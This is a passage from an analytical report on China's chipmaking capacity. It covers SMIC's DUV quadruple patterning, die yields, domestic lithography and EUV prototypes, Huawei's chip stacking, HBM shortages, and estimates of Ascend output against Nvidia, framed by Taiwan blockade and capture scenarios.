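
If Taiwan accepted the deal, China might have a nine-in-ten chance of getting the fabs undamaged, a two-in-three chance of having enough willing staff and an even chance of keeping the suppliers. Multiplying these gives 0.3, six times the figure for an invasion. But Collins and Erickson themselves call the scenario low-probability. If the chance that Taiwan accepts is one in four, c for a blockade falls to 0.075.

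This changes an earlier result. With c at 0.4, Chinese self-sufficiency made a blockade less attractive, because V fell by 60 and L by only 10. That holds only if c is above one sixth, which would require a better than 55% chance that Taiwan accepts. If c is lower, self-sufficiency makes a blockade more attractive, as it does an invasion or strikes.

### Beijing's plan to keep its companies out of foreign foundries

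In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that China's commerce ministry was considering restrictions on the use of foreign foundries. The ministry had asked companies about stopping these foundries, including TSMC, from making advanced processors to Chinese designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* (2026). Such a rule seems odd for a government that wants TSMC. It would affect companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, although Huawei had already lost access to TSMC in 2020. It would guarantee SMIC enough orders to pay for research and expansion, but it would also deprive Chinese designers of a better manufacturer. Officials had decided nothing and had no timetable, according to The Next Web's *China weighs export controls on its own AI models and chips*.

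Sherry Hsiao discussed the proposal in September in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, arguing that if Xi wanted Taiwan for its chip factories, separating China's AI industry from them would work against that aim. Hsiao thinks China already assumes it will have to build its AI industry without Taiwan's help, and that it wants unification regardless of any economic benefit.

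The ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies for export control on 16 October. The restricted items include technology for designing 2.5D and 3D AI chips, in which dies sit side by side on an interposer or are stacked, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, also mentions design technology for some AI processors and memory chips. Neither account mentions a ban on foreign foundries. But if officials decided that sending a chip's layout to TSMC counts as an export of design technology, they could refuse a licence, which could have a similar effect. Public comment on the draft ran until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and exporters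 already have to register certain transfers while the ministry prepares the final rules.

A ban would be stronger evidence for Hsiao's view if it hurt China more, but the United States is taking away most of the same access. After new American rules took effect on 19 November, TSMC began to halt some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer had a US licence, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). That mostly leaves Chinese AI chip designers with 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. Large Chinese buyers are also moving away from TSMC-made chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, but it and ByteDance are now expected to put domestic chips first, according to The News International's *China's tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions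 mount* (2026).

The proposal is only modest evidence against a capture motive, because a government that hoped to own TSMC in ten years would still want SMIC to have orders in the meantime. It is also no evidence that Beijing wants the fabs to survive. A government preparing to destroy TSMC would want to move Chinese companies to SMIC first, since that would lower L.

### When Chinese tools make captured fabs easier to run

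Chinese chips make TSMC's fabs less valuable to China. But Chinese chipmaking tools and chemicals could give China more reason to capture the fabs, because they could replace the supplies the West would withhold.

Suppose, in the invasion estimate, that ten years of work on tools and materials raises China's chance of supplying a captured fab from one in five to one in two. The chance of capturing a working fab then rises from 0.05 to 0.125. If V has meanwhile fallen from 100 to 40, the capture motive is still 5, so China's progress in making chips has not reduced it.

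In practice the two kinds of progress won't happen at the same rate. A fab needs all its inputs, so excellent Chinese etching machines are little help if the EUV machines have stopped. Once China can build many EUV machines, it can equip advanced fabs at home and needs Taiwan's much less. The capture motive would be strongest before then, when Chinese companies could repair EUV machines and supply their parts but not yet build many complete ones. If V were still 80 at that point, the capture motive would be worth 10, which is twice its present value but still very small next to the political value of Taiwan.

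Chinese-made chipmaking tools would matter more in a coerced takeover, where the main Western response short of war is to withhold parts and service. If China could supply these itself, Washington would have little leverage over TSMC's new owners. The same tools would also help SMIC keep operating under sanctions, so China would lose less if TSMC's fabs were destroyed.

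## How advanced are the chips that China can make at home?

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre of silicon. TSMC's N3P, used to make the processors for Nvidia's newest AI chips, fits about 224 million. The research group Epoch AI, which published these figures in September 2026, expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, because both companies will keep improving.

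SMIC reached its current level without EUV, using older DUV machines that come almost entirely from ASML. How much China would lose with TSMC depends on how good SMIC's chips are, how many it can make, and whether it could keep making them if its foreign suppliers stopped supplying it.

### Printing fine circuits with DUV

The pitch of a pattern is the distance from one line to the next. The smallest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

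2 × k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ reflects how well the fab controls everything else. The physical minimum for k₁ is 0.25. The best immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and have an NA of 1.35, which gives a minimum pitch of 71 nm, though in practice fabs stop at about 80 nm. The finest wires on an N+3 chip have a pitch of 32.5 nm.

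Besides splitting a pattern over several exposures, SMIC uses a method for its finest layers that multiplies the lines between exposures. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, worked out from cross-sections how SMIC makes the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor. The process runs roughly like this:

1. A DUV machine prints lines 128 nm apart.
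2. Another machine coats the lines with a thin film. An etching machine then removes the film from the flat surfaces, which leaves a wall on each side of every line.
3. A further etch removes the original lines. Two walls remain for each of them, so the pitch is now 64 nm.
4. The fab repeats steps 2 and 3, using the walls as the new lines, and the pitch falls to 32 nm.
5. The DUV machine exposes the layer again, often more than once, to cut the long parallel lines to the right lengths.

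Engineers call this self-aligned quadruple patterning. SMIC appears to use it for the fins and the lowest wiring layer, and to stop after step 3 for the next two wiring layers, which have pitches of 38 and 40 nm. TSMC's N6, an older process of similar density, needs only double patterning for its wiring and prints several layers with EUV.

Every extra round adds deposition, etching and cleaning, so each wafer spends longer in the fab and has more chances to pick up a defect. A DUV machine that exposes a layer three times instead of once gets through a third as many wafers. The cuts in step 5 must also be accurate, because when lines are 32 nm apart, a cut that lands 8 nm off target starts to damage the neighbouring line. Small errors in the walls also make the wires uneven, and Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width.

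### Huawei's Kirin 9030

The best public evidence on SMIC's N+3 process comes from Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process in the phone's Kirin 9030 processor and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Six months later, Ahmad and Wagner of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published detailed measurements from their own teardown. They put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's N6 at 107.7 million.

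N+3's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop chips, which Intel makes on its 18A process with a 36 nm pitch. But Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026) points out that SMIC's closely spaced wires only connect transistors within a small block of the circuit, and that 18A is denser overall and much more efficient. SMIC got much of N+3's density from layout. It uses only two fins per transistor, puts electrical contacts directly over the working part of the transistor, and leaves less space between neighbouring blocks. Fewer fins mean less current, and the tighter layout is harder to design for and manufacture.

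The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier, but its efficiency is much worse. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per unit of energy. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's core design and some from SMIC's process, and a teardown can't fully separate the two.

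SMIC still has some room to improve with DUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate what its next two processes could achieve:

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | In production, with some EUV |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | In production, DUV only |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 (estimate) | Likely in Ascend chips from late 2028 |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 (estimate) | Possible within about five years |
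| TSMC N3P | 224 | In production, with EUV |

SMIC's N+4 process would match the density that TSMC reached with its 5 nm process in 2020, so Huawei's AI chips would reach that density about eight years after TSMC did. N+4 would need quadruple patterning on more layers. N+5 would probably also require moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, which SMIC has never done in production.

### Why large dies suffer most

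If defects land at random, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, an earlier phone chip of 137 mm², and assumes that 70% of its dies work. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same defect rate gives much worse results for AI chips, which are far larger:

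| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950, each of two dies | 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, each of two dies | 665 | 18% |
| Close to the largest printable die | 800 | 12% |

Doubling a die's area squares its yield, so a 35% yield at 400 mm² falls to 12% at 800 mm². A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², and 50 would work, enough for 25 chips with two dies each. It holds about 65 dies of 800 mm², and only 8 would work. Splitting the processor into two dies therefore triples the output, with the same 800 mm² of silicon in each finished chip.

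Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei moved to smaller dies for the Ascend 950. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, which could make large ones with good yields, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also predicts that Chinese designers will combine small dies with advanced packaging. This complicates the package and slows communication between the two halves. The formula also somewhat underestimates the yield of usable AI chips, because they contain many identical cores and a designer can switch off a faulty one and still sell the chip.

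SMIC doesn't publish its yields. A March 2025 headline in Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade paper, put them at a third of TSMC's, and members of the industry forum SemiWiki discussed a figure of 30% for SMIC's 5 nm process that year. If TSMC's yield is around 90%, a third of it is 30%, so both figures could come from the same rumour.

Neither yield figure comes with a die size, so both are hard to interpret. If a 30% yield is for a 100 mm² phone chip, it implies 1.2 defects per square centimetre, and fewer than 1% of Ascend 950 dies would work. If it is for a 600 mm² die, it implies 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and 45% of Ascend 950 dies would work. The higher defect rate can't be right for N+3 today, because Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 units of one version of the Ascend 950 in 2026. At that defect rate, they would take well over a million wafers, more than anyone thinks SMIC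 can process at these nodes in a year. A yield between 20% and 45% seems plausible for the Ascend 950 die.

### How many advanced wafers?

Estimates of capacity also differ widely. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's total output of these wafers at under 20,000 a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). New production lines take time to reach capacity, so output could be well below it, but that probably doesn't explain all of the difference. If SMIC made nothing else, it could produce about 0.6 million good Ascend 950 dies a month from 20,000 wafers at a 20% yield, or about 2.9 million from 45,000 wafers at a 45% yield.

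China wants to raise output to 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one or two years and add another 500,000 by 2030, according to Nikkei's sources. UBS had heard the target was 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027, according to a compilation by Improve the News. TrendForce reported that SMIC spent $8.1 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2025 and expected to spend about the same in 2026. SMIC's flat budget seems unlikely to pay for a fivefold increase that quickly, so other companies would have to build much of the new capacity.

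Huawei is building its own fabs, and SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest foundry. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is doing this on government orders. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* gives a figure of several thousand wafers a month at Hua Hong by the end of 2026. That is a small addition, but with it, sanctions on SMIC alone would no longer stop all of China's 7 nm production.

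Demand for SMIC's 7nm capacity is intense. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this capacity as the most immediate limit on Chinese AI chips, but Epoch AI thinks memory currently limits Huawei more.

### Which machines and materials can China make?

Quadruple patterning shifts much of the work from lithography to deposition and etching, which suits China because its toolmakers are strong in both. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in deposition and etching equipment. This is weak evidence of their strength, since KLA mainly sells inspection equipment, but ChinaTalk also views the Chinese tools favourably. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, has also developed an etching process for memory chips with cells stacked in three dimensions.

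China is much weaker in lithography. ASML has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In June 2026 the group expected China to make them at commercial scale only in the mid-2030s, but a month later news broke that production had begun (ChinaTechNews, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, 2026). The maker is Shanghai Aishengna, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (The Straits Times, 2026). ASML makes about 130 of the machines a year. Shanghai Aishengna plans to deliver about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, according to *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026).

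The news doesn't quite refute the forecast, because five machines a year is hardly commercial scale. But 25 machines could matter more than the comparison with ASML suggests. If a machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day, and each advanced wafer needs 50 immersion exposures, one machine could support 2,400 wafers a month. Twenty-five could support 60,000, which is SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2026.

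That would require Chinese machines as fast and accurate as ASML's, but a source told Reuters that they still trail ASML's, according to Evertiq's *Kina inleder serieproduktion av egen DUV-litografiutrustning* (2026). The gap may be tolerable for ordinary 28 nm chips, but it may not be for 7 nm chips, where a few nanometres of misalignment can ruin a layer. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine of that class. A fab could use Chinese machines for its coarser layers much sooner and save its ASML machines for the finest ones. Chinese customers are still buying ASML's machines, and provided about 16% of the company's sales in the first half of 2026.

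Inspection gets less attention than lithography but may be almost as serious a problem. A fab has to measure how well each layer lines up with the one below and find defects too small for an ordinary microscope. It can't raise its yield without knowing why dies fail, and multiple patterning adds many more steps to check. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) names high-end measurement and lithography as areas where China remains far behind.

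China's worst gap in materials is photoresist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the kind used in immersion DUV machines, according to James's article on Aishengna. Photoresist keeps for only about a year, so an embargo could stop SMIC's advanced lines even if every machine still worked. It could stop a captured TSMC fab in the same way.

China has done better with design software. Huawei has used Chinese tools to design several generations of phone chips for SMIC's 7 nm processes, even though the US blacklist keeps it from using the main American programs.

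SMIC could therefore produce less during a war over Taiwan than it does now. Chinese etching and deposition tools would keep some production going, but no Chinese supplier could soon replace the imported photoresist, lithography machines and inspection tools.

### The Chinese EUV machine

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine, partly from components of older ASML systems. The prototype, completed in early 2025, produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants it to make chips by 2028, though Reuters's sources thought 2030 was more realistic, according to TrendForce. Mirrors are among the biggest problems. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* notes that only the German company Zeiss can make them precisely enough.

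In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a separate prototype of a 15-watt EUV light source. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's production machines have used sources of 250 watts or more for years. With a 15-watt source, a machine would take almost 17 times as long to expose each wafer as it would with a 250-watt one. Langdao Silex expects to sell its source in three to five years, but a complete machine would also need mirrors, a stage that positions the wafer to within about a nanometre, and software to coordinate them.

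The experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, the EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, compared China's light source to one from a South Korean company, which has also printed a pattern but has had little effect on commercial chipmaking. Ahn also suspected that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless.

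The early start of DUV production suggests that outside forecasts of Chinese lithography may be too pessimistic. But making a first working chip is much easier than building a machine that runs all day in a fab. ASML needed well over a decade to get from the first to the second, even with help from Zeiss and the world's other specialist suppliers. Even if China makes an EUV chip in 2028, most of SMIC's AI chips will very probably still come from DUV machines in the early 2030s.

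### LogicFolding

Huawei's main way of compensating for the lack of EUV is to stack chips. Its LogicFolding technique splits a block of circuitry between two dies and bonds them face to face, connecting them through tiny matching copper pads. Transistors that would have been joined by a long wire can then sit one above the other, and the shorter wires reduce delays and power use. The two layers also hold up to twice as many transistors on the same footprint, but the transistors are still made on a 5–7 nm-class process.

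Huawei first used folding, or stacked logic, in phone chips. It reports that its first folded Kirin, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, 41% lower power and a 13% higher top clock speed. It aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. The Ascend line is due to adopt folding only in 2030, according to Epoch AI. That date might move forward, since in September 2026 Huawei brought the next Ascend, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. The 960 won't have stacked logic, however.

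Huawei's density figures need careful interpretation. Huawei says its 2025 phone chip has 155 million transistors per square millimetre, but Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million for the process that made it. For stacked chips, Huawei also counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's 2031 target to 295 million on their own measure. They get 460 million when they count both layers of the MI450X, an AI chip that AMD planned for 2026. Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked processor in 2028, on a 1.6 nm-class process.

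AI chips are also much harder to fold than phone chips. If the fab bonds whole wafers together, it can't choose which dies to pair, and both dies in a pair have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, 49% of folded phone chips would work, compared with 12% for dies the size of an Ascend 950's and under 2% for the largest dies, before counting bonding failures. Testing dies first and bonding only the good ones avoids wasting good dies on bad ones, but placing dies individually with enough precision is slow. Heat is another obstacle, because an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip.

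China's packaging companies are large and capable, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in this way. Most of the bonding machines come from Europe, and American export controls don't cover them. LogicFolding would make Huawei less dependent on EUV but more dependent on companies such as Austria's EV Group, at least until Chinese alternatives improve. Naura showed its first machine for this kind of bonding in March 2026.

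### Full fabs at older nodes

Chinese foundries are doing very well away from the leading edge. According to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, and its net profit nearly tripled to $479 million. SMIC also told customers to expect higher prices. Its revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, 91% of which came from China.

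Most of this business is in older chips. SMIC's total capacity was equivalent to 1.097 million eight-inch wafers a month in the second quarter, according to AnySilicon. That is about 490,000 of the 12-inch wafers that advanced chips use, so an advanced capacity of 20,000 to 60,000 would be 4–12% of the total. SMIC also benefits from the AI boom through chips other than AI processors. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited the strong third quarter to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, all of which AI servers need in large numbers.

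China could therefore replace much of what it buys from Taiwan at these nodes, which lowers its loss if Taiwan's fabs stop (L) but barely changes the fabs' value as a prize (V). Even the older nodes still depend on imports, though. A 28 nm process needs immersion lithography machines and matching photoresist, nearly all of which China imports.

### Chinese claims

The state-run Global Times regularly quotes a more flattering view. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap with the international frontier is "no longer wide". That claim is reasonable for older chips and etching tools, but very hard to defend for the processors that train AI models, given an outside measurement of half the density and yields that are probably well below TSMC's.

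The same article mentions a lithography platform from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment that, the company says, has helped make more than 10 million wafers. The figure may well be true, but it is evidence of strength in older chips, because this "dry" machine lacks the liquid under the lens that DUV needs for its finest patterns. The article also cites China's chip exports, which more than doubled to $341 billion in the first ten months of 2026. That total is weak evidence about SMIC, because it includes memory from Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, and memory prices have risen sharply.

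Others in China are more cautious. In *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, says China has made great progress in chip design but still lags in advanced manufacturing. Ma also reports that in August an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning agency, promised a stronger push for "decisive breakthroughs" in the most important chip technologies, which suggests that the agency doesn't think China has made them yet.

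## How many AI chips can China make without foreign parts?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimate, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so the gap in total computing power is much wider, at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Only about one Ascend in six contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China.

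### The estimate for 2026

Epoch AI built up the total from the memory that Huawei could get, because each kind of memory fits only certain chips:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
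| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The last column is rounded. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has smaller dies than the older 910C and counts for less by this measure, at about 0.5 compared with nearly 0.8. The 950 adds modes for less precise arithmetic, but Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast in the 4-bit mode.

Some rows have much stronger evidence behind them than others. The 950PR figure is a shipping plan that Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI estimated the stockpile by taking the HBM that China had bought before the export controls and subtracting what Huawei had already used. It estimated smuggling from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and it calls the result highly speculative. Even so, the total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this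 year.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

SMIC can probably make enough processor dies. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need about 2.1 million working dies, and even at the lowest figures for its capacity and yield, SMIC could make 0.6 million a month if it made nothing else.

HBM is harder to get because China has only just begun to make it, and because a fault in one layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer is added correctly 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks work, but if the rate is 90%, only 43% do. CXMT could process about 290,000 memory wafers a month by the end of 2025, according to Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), but in Epoch AI's model only 5,000 of them go to HBM. A new wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so most of the HBM capacity CXMT added during 2026 will supply chips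 made in 2027.

Huawei responded by designing a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. Its memory appears to be close to LPDDR, the kind used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei hasn't confirmed this, but Epoch AI infers it from the chip's specifications and from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

Slower memory does less harm in some tasks than in others. When a user sends a question to an AI model, the chip first processes the whole question at once. This stage, called prefill, takes a lot of calculation for each byte the chip fetches from memory. The chip then writes the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode, and must reread the model's stored parameters for each piece. If each piece requires reading 80 gigabytes, the 950PR, whose memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, could produce 20 pieces a second.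 The 950DT has the same processor but HBM-class memory that moves 4 terabytes a second, so it could produce 50. (Real systems share each reading among many users, but the 950PR's disadvantage remains.) Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

### Taiwanese dies and Korean memory

Huawei's earlier output depended heavily on parts it could no longer buy openly. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Huawei used a Chinese proxy company to obtain about 3 million 7 nm dies from TSMC, equivalent in computing power to about 1 million H100s. That is more computing power than Huawei will ship in all of 2026.

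Those TSMC dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Together they would require roughly 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if packaging ruined a fifth of them. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC made some of the dies. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, raises the possibility that nearly all of them came from TSMC. The die counts are consistent with either view. SemiAnalysis expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026.

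The memory came mainly from South Korea. Chinese buyers acquired about 13 million stacks of HBM before the American controls took full effect at the end of 2024, and Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them. Seven million arrived in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. SemiAnalysis calculates that the 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

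Sources disagree about what replaces this stock. Huawei says the 950 series uses its own memory, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet and that Huawei hasn't named its source. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The Information's sources include smugglers and Huawei customers. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, and nobody has published shipment records, so the amounts involved are very uncertain.

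Rising prices are evidence of the shortage. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei raised the price of a 950DT card by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That is close to Epoch AI's figure of $40,000 for a B300, a far better chip.

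### Output with Chinese HBM alone

If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM and made no chips with slower memory, its 2026 output would be the 240,000 950DTs in the table. That is about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects this output to rise about eightfold by 2028, to about 1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million that year, which would leave Huawei at about 1% of Nvidia's output.

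Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts that multiply together:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Nvidia's lead in total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |

Chinese memory makers are catching up quickly on the first row, but Nvidia's new chips will do much more with each gigabyte, so more Chinese HBM would help Huawei less in 2028 than it would today. Huawei compares a little better if output is measured by memory speed instead of computing speed, as it often should be for decode. By that measure, Huawei's output using Chinese memory rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

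These estimates all depend on how fast CXMT expands. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Borecraft, a small blog, reports that CXMT is already moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM. If CXMT stayed at twice Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would reach about 2% of Nvidia's output rather than 1%. But there is at least as much reason to think Epoch AI's 2026 figure is too high. *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba) reports that CXMT had to delay its HBM3 to the second half of the year, and Downing found no volume production as late as November.

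The 1% figure also leaves out the 950PR, an odd omission in an estimate of what China can make for itself. Including it raises China's 2026 output of chips with Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei could make similar chips in later years. Epoch AI sees no sign of this in Huawei's published plans through 2029, but adds that a severe enough shortage could change them.

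Smuggling is unlikely to close the gap. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would be about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this implausible and estimates that it would cost over $40 billion, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte. But HBM3E stacks hold 24 or 36 gigabytes, so at $4,000 each they cost more than $100 a gigabyte, and the total cost would be closer to $300 billion.

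Epoch AI's rough calculation for 2030 assumes that China will process 2 million memory wafers a month, well above one published estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making now. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) accounts for Huawei's latest launch dates and still projects that Huawei will be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030.

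### Earlier forecasts and more hopeful ones

Huawei has done better than the median forecast in McGuire's report, which was that it would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026. The report's deliberately aggressive forecast was twice as high for both years. Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips in 2025, according to the research firm IDC, and Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between the two forecasts.

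McGuire's claim about Huawei's share of computing power is better supported. Even in the aggressive forecast, Huawei's output of computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is also just under 4%. An error of several hundred thousand chips makes little difference to this comparison, though it matters a good deal to a Chinese company waiting for them.

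In September 2025 SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei would be unable to make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. It expected CXMT to supply enough HBM for only 250,000–300,000, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. Huawei used it anyway in the 950PR, which makes up half of its 2026 output. Without that chip the total would be 750,000, so SemiAnalysis was right about the HBM limit but didn't expect Huawei to use slower memory on this scale.

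Chinese and industry sources are more hopeful, especially about memory. Huawei plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The presentation will be at a chip design conference in San Francisco in February 2027, where CXMT will also show new work, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). Huawei's problem, however, is production volume. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* predicts that Chinese companies will reach volume production in 2026 or 2027, but that stacking the dies could then limit output.

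*华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), from the financial news site CFi.CN, cites brokers who see the 960DT as a likely foundation for training AI in China. They expect the 950DT to arrive in quantity only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, because of limited capacity rather than weak demand. If they are right, many of the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate will slip into 2027, and Huawei's 2026 total could fall towards 720,000 H100-equivalents.

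### Other Chinese designers

Huawei accounts for only about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies sell. IDC's count for 2025, in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, gives them 1.65 million cards in total, or 41% of the Chinese market:

| Company | Cards shipped in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 |
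| Cambricon | 116,000 |
| Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX together | about 200,000 |

Most other Chinese companies' AI chips are weaker than Huawei's. McGuire calculated that 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips would provide only 12% as much computing power as 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80% of China's domestic AI computing output, so including the other companies would raise the 2026 total from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.1 million.

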